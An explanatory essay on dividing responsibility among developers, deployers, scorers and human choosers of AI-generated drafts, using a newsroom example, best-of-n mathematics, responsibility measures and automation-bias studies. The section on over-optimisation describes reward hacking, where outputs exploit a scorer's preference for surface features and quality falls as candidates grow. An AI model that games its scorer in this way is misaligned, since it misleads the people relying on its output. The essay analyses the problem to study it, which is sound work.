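# Who Is Responsible When People Choose Among AI-Generated Outputs

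## The pipeline and the kinds of responsibility

Generative AI systems, which produce text, images or code on request, can make many versions of a thing almost as easily as one. A person then picks a version, trims or rewrites a set of them, or approves a step before it takes effect. Each version is a *candidate*, and the person who picks, filters or approves is the *chooser*. The *developer* is the organisation that built the AI model or system, and the *deployer* is the organisation that put it to use and designed the work around it. Sometimes they are the same company. How to divide responsibility among several contributors to one harm is an old problem in law and moral philosophy, but it is newer that the person who chose the harmful text may not have written any of it.

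In an invented case, a news firm's system writes 16 drafts of a short item about a business dispute. A scoring program rates the drafts and shows the four highest-rated to an editor, who publishes one. The published item contains the false claim that a real, named accountant stole from a client, and the accountant loses work as a result.

Real newsrooms come close to this. For *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 media professionals in Europe and the Asia-Pacific. One described producing ten short versions of a master article and checking them for factual accuracy.

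### Who controls which stage

| Stage | In the example | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Someone asks for an item on the dispute | Whoever writes the instructions and supplies the source material |
| Generation | The system writes 16 drafts | The developer, through the model; the deployer, through the settings and the number of drafts |
| Preselection | The scoring program ranks the drafts and drops 12 | Whoever set the scoring criteria and the cut-off |
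| Choice | The editor picks one of four | The chooser, within the shortlist |
| Check | Someone compares the item with the facts, or fails to | The checker, within the time and sources that the deployer allows |
| Use | The item goes out under the firm's name | The deployer, and whoever it authorises to publish |

Before the editor chose a draft, *preselection*, the automatic scoring, ranking or filtering that decides which candidates the chooser sees, had removed 12 of the 16. People tend to look at the editor's choice rather than this earlier step. If a harmless draft was among those 12, the editor could not have picked it. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) describes the same structure in recruitment, where the candidates are job applicants. When an AI ranks applicants early in the process, no human sees those who fall below the cut. The hiring manager still exercises real judgment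 at the end, but only over the applicants who remain.

How much of this the deployer controls depends on the scoring program's output. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of AI hiring systems, distinguishes scores, which leave the organisation to set the cutoff, from yes-or-no recommendations, which already propose an outcome. The news firm's program produces scores, so the firm is the one setting the cutoff at four. The firm also decides what to score. A program that gives lively copy higher scores may well move a startling accusation up the list, and the editor could not tell from the shortlist that this had happened.

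Control over the request is easy to underrate. Yu and colleagues asked three AI systems an open question whose answer was in a publicly accessible German investigation. Two failed to find the relevant figures and the third gave wrong ones. Once the researchers supplied the address of the source, all three answered correctly. This is a single illustrative case and doesn't show how often a better request helps, but here it produced correct answers, which choosing among the three original answers could not have done.

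The checker depends on the deployer too. According to *Can AI Judge You?*, a human reviewer needs access to the source evidence, a defined task and the authority to act on discrepancies. The deployer controls all three and also sets the workload. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, describes a newsroom that uses AI on more than 200 stories a day, where a human still checks every one. A journalist at a state-affiliated outlet in China told Yu and colleagues: "With my pay and resources I can only verify so far." A choice is *nominal* when the person lacks the time, information or power to choose otherwise.

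Developers sometimes place themselves outside the decision. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026) discusses a recruitment tool whose provider describes its intended use as leaving the decision to the recruiter. The paper argues that a provider whose tool supplies the information for a decision keeps part of the responsibility for the outcome. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, points out that the phrase "human in the loop" does not specify who is responsible for what. It recommends recording, for each stage, who can change a score or filter, who approves an external action and what happens when sources disagree.

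### Picking, editing and approving

Choosing can mean picking one of n outputs, as the editor does. This determines which text appears but leaves the wording as the machine wrote it. *Best-of-n* is the practice of generating n candidates and keeping the one that a person or a scoring program rates highest. How much choice a person has depends on the shortlist. A widely used scale of automation has ten levels, from a computer that gives no help to one that decides everything. Systems at levels in between offer every option, a few, or just one. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) found that 20 of 36 papers on tools for exploring data visually described systems that offer a few options.

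A chooser who curates a set and edits it also controls content. One journalist at a German public broadcaster told Yu and colleagues that she has AI draft replies to audience complaints. She supplies the background, says what the reply should cover, then checks and reworks the draft. Even small edits can change the meaning. Another interviewee noted that "they opened their shops again" is neutral, while "they could open their shops again" hints at an earlier attack. An editor who changed "is accused of taking the money" to "took the money" would have made the false statement personally, even if AI wrote the rest.

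Approving differs from choosing among candidates because an approver often sees only one proposed step, to accept or refuse. The step comes from an AI agent, a system that takes actions, such as running code or searching the web, to complete a task. A *scaffold* is software that links several AI calls or agents so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts the users of agents into five roles, from most to least involved: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

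Software development offers the clearest example. An agent writes a change to a program, and a developer reads it, approves it and merges it. Farrag and Saber (2026) observe in *Where Accountability Lives* that the approval records that a party with authority performed an action, but not what that party understood. If the news firm worked this way, one agent might gather sources, another write the copy and another the headline, and the false claim could enter in the research notes, long before the editor saw any of the story.

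### What "responsible" can mean

In the 1960s, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several senses of "responsibility" with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer reprints and analyses in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew because that was his job, which is *role-responsibility*. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, which is *causal responsibility*. He blamed the winter storms, and a storm can be responsible in that sense too. The doctors considered him responsible for his actions because he had normal mental capacities. The courts held him legally responsible for the loss of life, and he was also morally responsible for it. Hart treated both as forms of liability.

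Later writers have rearranged Hart's list. *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* (Vincent 2011) distinguishes six concepts. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), in its discussion of military AI, summarises the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which lists five: causal, moral, legal and role responsibility, and virtue, meaning how trustworthy a person or organisation is. Boxer also treats virtue as a separate kind, whereas Hart included it under role responsibility. The Declaration adds that responsibility is always *to* somebody. In the example, that somebody is first of all the accountant.

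*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) gives the most usable version for AI. It keeps four senses of responsibility and states conditions for each. It assumes that an AI system can be a cause but cannot bear legal or moral responsibility, since it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act otherwise.

Causal responsibility, on their account, takes only being *a* cause. They test for it with the NESS condition, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Suppose all four shortlisted drafts accused the accountant. The editor is still a cause of the accusation being published, even though picking a different draft would have changed nothing. A draft containing the claim and the decision to publish that draft were together enough to put the claim before the public, and without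 the decision they would not have been. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, instead quantify how much the human contributes to what the whole system does. Almost everyone in the pipeline passes the NESS test, so what distinguishes them is how much difference each person's action made.

Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. Porter and colleagues add that a person must be able to carry them out with the support available. *What's my role?* (2024), on safety-critical AI, mentions three ways in which roles fail: nobody has the task, two people have it, or the person who has it hasn't been told. The first could easily happen at the news firm if the editor assumes that the scoring program screens for accuracy and the engineers assume that the editor does, so that nobody checks it.

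Moral responsibility for an outcome means being a fit target of praise or blame for it. It roughly requires control and knowledge as well as causation. In everyday speech, the phrase often means an obligation, a use that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* sets aside. R. A. Duff's *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) separates having to answer for something from being to blame for it. A guest who breaks the host's vase owes an explanation, but avoids blame by explaining that a running child pushed them into it. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, thinks that Hart put too much weight on blame and that responsibility is, at its most basic, the ability to account for oneself by giving reasons. This fits the chooser well, because it is fair to ask an editor why they chose a draft before anyone knows whose fault the error in it was.

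### Three routes to legal liability

*Legal liability* means being bound by law to pay, make a correction or be punished. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, it most often rests on negligence, which is roughly carelessness that the law makes someone pay for. According to Porter and colleagues, the defendant must have owed the injured person a duty of care and breached it, the breach must have caused the harm, and the harm must fall within the scope of the duty. Courts compare the defendant's conduct with what a reasonable person doing the same job would have done. An editor who published without reading would struggle to meet that standard, but one who had checked the claim against an official record that later turned out to be wrong might well meet it.

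Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product can owe compensation for an injury no matter how careful the maker was. Criminal law has strict offences too. Duff gives the example of causing polluting matter to enter controlled waters, where a person is guilty even if they had no reasonable way of knowing they were doing it. Duff thinks such convictions are unjust.

Vicarious liability is legal responsibility for a wrong committed by someone else, typically an employer's responsibility for a wrong by an employee. The employee must first have committed a wrong, which the law then attributes to the employer as well. The same can apply to an agent in the legal sense, a person who acts on another's behalf. It does not apply to an AI agent, because software is not a legal person and cannot commit a legal wrong. So the news firm may be vicariously liable for its editor, but its liability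 for the text-writing system, if any, must rest on some other ground, such as the firm's own carelessness in setting up the process. Contracts also matter, but they generally bind only the parties to them, so the terms on which the firm licensed the system do not bind the accountant. False and damaging statements about people fall under defamation law, which has its own rules on fault.

### Where the kinds come apart

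Small changes to the example show that someone can bear one kind of responsibility without another. If the editor had checked and found the theft in a skilfully forged court record, the editor would have caused the publication but would hardly be to blame for it, while the firm might still have to pay. If the editor had published without reading and the draft happened to be clean, the editor would have failed in the role and, in a sense, morally, but nobody could sue because nobody was harmed. A manager who had cut the time for checking to one minute per item might deserve more blame than the editor but never appear in a lawsuit. Porter and colleagues call causation a necessary condition of liability, but vicarious liability fits that condition poorly, since the employer pays for what the employee caused.

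Most writers on AI worry about the opposite mismatch. Douer and Meyer note that the law may hold a person fully responsible for a bad outcome to which they contributed very little. Porter and colleagues describe the nearest person as a "liability sink" for the legal costs of a system's failure and a "moral crumple zone" for the blame. One journalist whom Yu and colleagues interviewed recalled a coworker who had to leave her position over an AI-generated image in a news report. The journalist pitied the coworker, who had been busy and stressed, but still thought the outcome was right, saying "we own our stories".

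A person can also be open to blame for AI-assisted work without getting credit for it. Ye (2026) compares two cases in *When No One Owns the Judgment*. A peer reviewer who submits a model's objections to a paper stays formally responsible for a judgment that the reviewer may be unable to defend. A journalist who fully understands and stands behind an AI-assisted story may lose credit for it once the assistance is known. The editor in the example could face both attitudes if people praised the machine for a brilliant draft but blamed the editor for a false one.

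A text can even carry the name of someone who had no part in choosing it. In *Journalist Accuses Ohio's Main Newspaper of Slapping Her Name on an AI*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports that a journalist accused Cleveland.com of running an AI "Express Desk" article under her byline, without her knowledge, while she was on her honeymoon.

Whether choosing an output makes it yours may depend on what "yours" means. It might mean that your choice changed the outcome, that people may fairly praise or blame you for it, that you count as its author, or that you have to pay for the damage it does. In the editor's case, a program picked four drafts out of 16, and the editor picked one of those four. That could be enough to make the draft the editor's in one of these senses but not in another.

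## What choosing among candidates adds to the outcome

In the causal sense, an output is yours to the extent that your choice changed the outcome. The scoring program's cut and the editor's pick both affect what readers see, even though neither adds a word to the text. Under simple assumptions, we can calculate how large each effect is.

### Best-of-n, step by step

In best-of-n, a model writes n independent drafts in response to the same request. A scorer then gives each draft a number. The scorer is usually a "reward model", a second model trained on people's judgments of which of two texts is better. The system keeps the highest-scoring draft, and the model that writes the drafts doesn't change.

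The gain from choosing comes from the variation in quality between drafts. If quality follows a normal distribution and the scorer ranks the drafts perfectly, the best of two drafts is on average 0.56 standard deviations better than a typical draft, the best of four is 1.03 better, and the best of 16 is 1.77 better. The gain from each extra draft shrinks quickly, and going from 16 drafts to 64 adds less than 0.6 standard deviations.

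Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved a limit that does not assume a bell curve. By the scorer's own ratings, the best of n drafts beats a fresh one from the same model at most n/(n+1) of the time. If a seventeenth draft is added to the 16, each of the 17 is equally likely to be the best, so the best one is among the original 16 in 16 cases out of 17, or 94%.

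Selection also shifts what the system as a whole tends to produce. The usual measure of this shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which takes the logarithm of how many times more likely selection made each winning draft and averages it over the winners. It is zero if selection changes nothing. Many papers gave the divergence for best-of-n as log n − (n−1)/n, with natural logarithms, which is 0.64 for n = 4 and 1.84 for n = 16.

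Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula gives an upper bound on the divergence, not its exact value. In their counterexample, a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a scorer rates 1 higher. Selection can at most double the frequency of 1, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. For longer texts, where the model almost never writes the same draft twice, the formula is nearly exact.

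The divergence limits the gain. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that when quality is normally distributed, no selection method with divergence K can gain more than √(2K) standard deviations. For best-of-16 that limit is 1.92, not far above the 1.77 that a perfect scorer achieves.

Best-of-n selection can make any particular draft at most n times as likely as before, so it can make a rare draft much more likely but cannot produce one the model would never have written.

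### A false claim in one draft out of fifty

Suppose each draft the model writes about the business dispute has an independent 2% chance of falsely accusing the accountant of theft. The probability that none of the 16 drafts makes the accusation is 0.98^16, or 72.4%, so the probability that at least one does is 27.6%.

In the simple case where the firm always publishes the top-rated draft, the risk of publishing a false one depends on how the scorer ranks false drafts. If the ratings have nothing to do with truth, the risk stays at 2%, because a bigger pool has the same proportion of false drafts on average. If the scorer always puts false drafts above clean ones, one false draft in the pool is enough, and the risk rises to 27.6%. If it always puts false drafts last, the firm publishes one only when all 16 are false, which in practice never happens.

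| Drafts (n) | Average gain with a perfect scorer (standard deviations) | Upper bound on KL divergence | Risk if ratings are unrelated to truth | Risk if false drafts always come first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 2% | 7.8% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 2% | 27.6% |
| 64 | 2.34 | 3.17 | 2% | 72.6% |

Most real scorers presumably fall in between. One that scores lively copy highly might be three times as likely to rank any given false draft first as any given clean one. With 16 drafts, the risk would then be about 5%.

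The editor's choice can greatly change how often a false draft is published. With the worst scorer, the shortlist of four contains a false draft 27.6% of the time, and an editor who takes the top draft publishes a false one just as often. Picking at random among the four lowers that rate to 8%. An editor who recognises the false claim on reading it, and picks a clean draft whenever there is one, publishes a false draft only when all four are false, about once in 4,000 items.

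All of this assumes that errors occur independently across drafts. If the false claim comes from a faulty document supplied with the request, the drafts will tend to share it. In the extreme case, 2% of requests produce 16 false drafts and the rest produce none. The risk is then 2% regardless of the ratings or which draft is chosen. To reduce the risk, someone must check the claim against another source and have the power to refuse every draft.

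An editor who always takes the top-ranked draft does the same thing whether the risk is 2% or 27.6%. The difference in risk comes from the scoring rule combined with the number of drafts, n. A bad scorer does no harm when there is only one draft, and 16 drafts are no riskier than one when the ratings are unrelated to truth. At the news firm, a manager might raise n to get livelier copy while an engineer on another team trains the scorer on readers' clicks. Each could truthfully say that their decision would have been harmless without the other's, but both decisions helped cause the extra risk. The firm is better placed than either of them to notice the combination.

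### When more candidates make the result worse

An imperfect scorer that was not designed to put false accusations first can have a similar effect once n is large enough. Engineers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a fixed "gold" model in place of human judges and training other scorers to imitate it. As they selected more strongly by an imitating scorer's ratings, the gold model's score first rose, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and then fell.

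An imperfect scorer is not enough to explain the fall in quality. If ratings and true quality jointly follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.5, best-of-16 gives half the gain a perfect scorer would, about 0.88 standard deviations, and extra drafts always help a little. For quality to fall, the scorer has to be especially unreliable on the drafts it rates highest. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) point to such errors and prove that with an imperfect scorer, best-of-n can get worse once n passes a threshold.

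The calculation is the same as for the false claim. The chance that the winning draft comes from the scorer's top 2% is 2% with one draft, 27.6% with 16 and 72.6% with 64. A scorer fault that affects only those top drafts would barely show up if the firm tested the scorer on typical drafts, yet it would affect most winning drafts when there are 64 to choose from.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, true quality either moves in one direction as the number of candidates, n, grows or changes direction exactly once. So where quality rises and then falls, there is a single best n, which they call the hacking threshold. Finding it requires knowing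 both the true quality and the score for a sample of outputs. In some cases, selecting by score lowers quality from the start, and it is best not to select at all.

Choosing from a larger pool of answers can greatly reduce accuracy. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model answer the same problems up to 512 times each and kept the answer that a scorer rated highest. On school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and had dropped to 71.5% by 512 answers per problem. On a harder set of reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. They note that scorers tend to give higher ratings to certain formats and surface patterns, and that a large pool contains more wrong answers with these features.

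Their remedy is to subtract points from answers that differ from the model's typical ones. With this penalty, accuracy on the school problems was still 81.1% at n = 512, but accuracy on the harder problems fell anyway, from 18.5% to 11.0%. Selecting by the penalty alone, without the scorer, reached 22.1% on the harder problems. The experiment used a three-billion-parameter model and far more candidates than a newsroom is likely to want, so it is little help in estimating where the turning point would be for 16 news drafts.

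The gain also depends on how much human judgment went into training the scorer. Aouad and colleagues find that it grows with the square root of either the divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons in the scorer's training data, whichever is smaller. To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of a human judge, collected 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and trained smaller scorers on up to 300,000 comparisons. Their formula fitted the results closely. Since the divergence of best-of-n grows roughly like log n, the formula suggests that n can usefully grow only about as fast as the number of comparisons. A deployer who buys a scorer and then raises n from 16 to 256 changes how much the process relies on that scorer, even though the scorer is the same.

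The choice of n therefore affects more than computing cost. Someone has to find out whether the current value helps or hurts. The editor can't, because they see only the drafts that scored well, but the firm could run 100 past requests with one draft each and again with 16, and have someone check the top-rated draft each time. With the worst scorer, it would expect about 28 false items with 16 drafts, compared with two with one draft.

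### How much information a pick contains

Picking one of four drafts supplies at most 2 bits of information, as much as answering two yes-or-no questions, and picking one of 16 supplies at most 4 bits. A choice supplies the maximum only if every option was equally likely to be picked. An editor who takes the top-ranked draft 90% of the time, and otherwise picks evenly among the other three, supplies 0.63 bits on average.

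Choosing among candidates adds very little information compared with the amount in a whole text. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) defines the human share of an AI-assisted text as the information the text shares with the person's input, divided by all the information in the text. The share was highest when people gave the model a full text to polish, and lower when they gave it a summary, a title or just a subject. Human annotators compared 1,500 pairs of texts whose measured shares differed clearly, and their judgments matched the measure about 96% of the time.

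Xie and colleagues measured prompts, but the same calculation works for picks. If the firm's item has 150 words at, say, three bits each, the text contains 450 bits, and the editor's pick accounts for less than half a per cent of them.

Bits measure how much of the text a choice determines, not how much the outcome depends on that choice. With the worst scorer, a choice of at most two bits is the only difference between an editor who publishes a false claim 27.6% of the time and one who does so once in 4,000 items. For the accountant, those two bits matter more than the other 448.

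### The ResQu measure

Douer and Meyer's ResQu model also counts bits, but it measures how far the person's choice departs from what one could predict from the system's. Let Y be the option that the system ranks first and X the option that the person chooses. The human share is

H(X|Y) / H(X).

H(X), the entropy of X, is the average uncertainty, in bits, about what the person will choose. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the system's ranking. The share is 0 for a person who always follows the system and 1 for a person whose choices are unrelated to its ranking.

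Suppose the four shortlisted drafts always take the same four angles on a story, and each angle ranks first equally often. The editor takes the top-ranked draft 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three with equal probability. The editor then chooses each angle equally often, so H(X) is 2 bits. H(X|Y) is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂(0.1/3), or 0.63 bits, and the share, H(X|Y)/H(X), is about 0.31. If the editor takes the top-ranked draft 99% of the time, H(X|Y) falls to 0.10 bits and the share to about 0.05.

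The share can also be written as (H(X,Y) − H(Y))/H(X), as in Douer and Meyer's original paper. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) found that the model predicted laboratory behaviour well, but it misprints the numerator as H(X,Y) − H(X). That is the uncertainty about the system's ranking given the person's choice, rather than about the person's choice given the ranking.

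In the original paper, Douer and Meyer applied the model to an invented weapon system that classifies objects as targets or not and leaves the final decision to a human. They assumed that the human combines all available information perfectly. When the system was more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from other objects, the human share fell below 20%. The share was the same whether the human had to authorise each attack or only had the power to stop it, because the same person decided with the same information in both cases. They conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

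A low share doesn't necessarily mean that the person did the job badly. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) studies a cheese factory in Israel where an alert tells the operator that a milk tank is empty and needs washing. About once a month, a faulty sensor gives a false alert, and washing the tank ruins the milk. But 99.975% of alerts are correct, while operators put their own chance of judging a tank correctly at 90%. Even when the operator suspects a false alert, the expected cost is about 11 shekels for obeying it and about 748 for going to look. The best policy is therefore always to obey, which gives the operator a share of zero. Managers at the factory still held the operator fully responsible for the spoiled milk.

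The opposite case is a bigger problem for the measure, because careful checking can score lower than random choice. An editor who ignores the ranking and draws lots gets a share of 1, the maximum, while one who checks all four drafts against the sources and nearly always agrees with the ranking gets a share close to 0.

Two editors can even have the same share and very different results. Suppose the ratings are unrelated to truth, so the top draft is false 2% of the time. One editor reads it and switches to a clean draft only when it is false. The other reads nothing and switches at random in 2% of cases. Both have a share of about 0.09, but the first almost never publishes the false claim, while the second publishes it 2% of the time. ResQu measures how far people depart from the system, even if they do so at random.

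### Counting what would have had to be different

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines responsibility for a single event instead of using an average. A person's degree of responsibility is 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for the outcome to depend on that person's action. When a politician wins an election 6–5, every supporter's vote is decisive, so N is 0 and each supporter has a degree of 1. At 11–0, five other supporters would have had to switch before any one vote mattered, so N is 5 and each has a degree of 1/6.

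An editor with a veto who lets the false story through has a degree of responsibility of 1, since using the veto would have stopped it. If three editors all vote to publish, each editor's degree depends on the voting rule. If publication needs a majority, each has a degree of 1/2, because one other editor would have had to vote against the story for that editor's vote to be decisive. If it needs all three votes, each editor in effect has a veto and a degree of 1. If one vote is enough, each has a degree of 1/3.

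The power to refuse matters in the same way when a single editor picks. If all four shortlisted drafts contain the false claim and the editor has to publish one, the editor's degree of responsibility is 1/2, because the choice would have made a difference only if one of the other drafts had not contained it. If the editor can reject the whole shortlist, the degree is 1.

These degrees do not have to add up to a fixed total. Three editors who each hold a veto each have a degree of 1, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, a later paper (2014) on the measure, states that the measure does not behave like a probability. A court could not use the degrees directly as each person's share of the damages.

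The measure reflects care no better than ResQu does. An editor who rejects an accurate top draft at random and happens to pick the false one has a degree of 1. On a panel of three, an editor who checks the false draft honestly, misses the error and votes with the majority has a degree of 1/2, and so does a colleague who votes the same way without reading it.

Chockler and Halpern deal with part of this through a separate *degree of blame*. Chockler (2016) explains in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the degree of responsibility assumes that all the relevant facts are known. The degree of blame is the average degree of responsibility over the situations that the person thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely each seemed. In Chockler and Halpern's example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows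 which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Blame can depend on what someone *should* have known instead of what they did know. Suppose an editor with a veto approves the top draft unread. The editor's degree of blame for publishing the false claim is 0.02 if they have good reason to think that the ratings are unrelated to truth, but 0.276 if they should have known that the scorer puts false drafts first. Blame for the same approval can therefore vary greatly with what the firm told its editors about the scorer. Chockler and Halpern leave out intentions and alternative courses of action, which they think a moral judgment also needs.

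Douer and Meyer object that 1/(N+1) is calculated after the fact from one known set of actions, whereas a designer needs to know a person's average influence over many future cases. They add that people and machines usually do interdependent jobs, unlike voters, who are interchangeable. The objection is fair for designing a system, but an inquiry into the accountant's case would examine one known set of actions. ResQu doesn't suit that inquiry because it needs frequencies, which a single event can't provide.

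*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore proposes two other measures for single events. The first compares the conclusion supported by all the evidence with the conclusions that the system's information and the person's information would each support alone. The closer the overall conclusion is to the one supported by the person's information, the larger the person's share of responsibility. The second measures how reasonable the action was by comparing its expected value with that of the best action available at the time.

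In one example, a system flags something as a real signal. The probability that it is real is 72% based on the alert alone, 1% based on the person's own observation, and 8% based on both. The person rejects the alert, but the signal was real. Rejecting it was still entirely reasonable, and by this measure the person supplied 79% of the information.

These measures do better on the cases where the other two fail. If an editor's own research supports the system's recommendation as strongly as the system's information does, the editor gets an information share of one half, whereas ResQu would give close to 0. An editor who overrides the ranking at random, with no information of their own, gets an information share of 0, and a low score for reasonableness if the top draft was clearly the better choice. But using these measures requires knowing what the editor looked at before choosing and how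 reliable it was. A log that records only which draft the editor picked and when does not include this information.

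## How people choose from what an AI system shows them

Real editors fall somewhere between always taking the top-ranked draft and spotting every false claim. Psychologists have studied people between these extremes since the 1990s, first in flight simulators, then in fingerprint and face searches, and lately with language models. They call the main problem *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion, or to miss what it fails to flag, without enough checking.

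### Following wrong advice and missing what the machine missed

Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA on her research with Kathleen Mosier, distinguishes two errors. People make an *error of commission* when they follow a machine's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. They make an *error of omission* when they fail to notice a problem because the machine didn't flag it. An editor would make an error of commission by publishing a draft marked "recommended" when the source document contradicts it, and an error of omission by missing a false claim because the firm's fact-checking software didn't flag it.

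In an experiment by Skitka, 80 students flew simulated flights and responded to gauges and map markers. Half of them had an aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. Skitka warned them that the aid sometimes erred, while the gauges and map never did. Across 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on six more. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

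Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, and those without it to about 84. A deployer that looked only at the average would see an improvement and miss the new errors. Students who thought the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

### Picking from ranked lists

Fingerprint examiners, like the editor, choose from a shortlist. Software compares a print from a crime scene with a database and returns a ranked list of similar prints, and the examiner decides which, if any, came from the same finger. In *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (2012), Dror, Wertheim and colleagues gave 23 examiners 3,680 such lists as part of their normal casework and varied the position of the matching print. The examiners were more likely to declare a false match with a print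 at the top of the list, even when the true match was further down. Dror and Wertheim's earlier report on the research, *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (2011), also states that position mattered most when examiners spent little time on a comparison, and that the software's match scores had no effect.

A newer experiment with faces also found that scores had little influence on the final pick. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, showed 149 members of the public a photo of a robber and three faces that a recognition program had supposedly found. None was the robber, and the confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84 were assigned at random. People rated the face with the highest score as the most similar but picked all three about equally often. Almost three-quarters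 picked someone, although they could have answered "none of them". This kind of mistake has contributed to wrongful arrests.

In a second task, each face came with a random biographical detail. Of the people who picked a face, 51% picked the man who had supposedly committed similar crimes before, about twice as many as picked either of the others. The two tasks used faces of different races, so the biography may not be the whole explanation. For the news firm, though, a label such as "most engaging" could well influence an editor more than a number alone would.

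People often choose wrongly even when they are not shown a ranking. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues had software search more than a million Australian passport photos for the eight faces most like an applicant's. In half the trials, they replaced one of the eight with an older photo of the applicant. They showed the faces in random order, and participants had to find the applicant or report that the applicant was absent. Untrained people were right 47.6% of the time, and passport officers who used the software in their daily work were right 48.1% of the time. Officers with more years in the job did no better than newer officers. Seven specialist examiners were right 69.1% of the time, mainly because they picked fewer wrong faces.

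White and colleagues suspect that the software made the task harder, because a search of a million photos turns up strangers who look very much like the applicant. Preselecting drafts could make an editor's task harder in the same way, because a scorer that gives high scores to plausible copy would remove the clumsy falsehoods and leave the convincing ones.

### Doctors and wrong suggestions

Medical researchers can plant wrong suggestions and count how often doctors follow them. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans, with and without AI.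 The table gives the results by level of experience. Its last two columns cover healthy scans on which the AI raised a false alarm.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated clear, no AI | Brain scans rated clear, false AI alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
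| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestion, so some of the drop reflects the help that right suggestions gave. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that the system was simulated and that the figures don't carry over directly to practice. The aneurysm study has a baseline without AI, but each of its percentages is based on only 30 readings. Both studies suggest that experience gives people some protection, but years in the job did not help the passport officers. Stewart and Kukucka point out that experience can improve accuracy only if people find out whether their decisions were correct.

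Omission errors also occur in mammography. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists typically found 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI wrongly indicated no cancer. Eye tracking showed that they spent less time looking at the cancers the AI had missed.

### Trials with language models

Language models give advice in fluent prose, often with reasons and sources. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had each completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from the model GPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted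 errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Only half of that group's cases had a planted error, so the loss on those cases was probably nearer 28 points.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then look at a language model's answer with its sources and decide whether to change their own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

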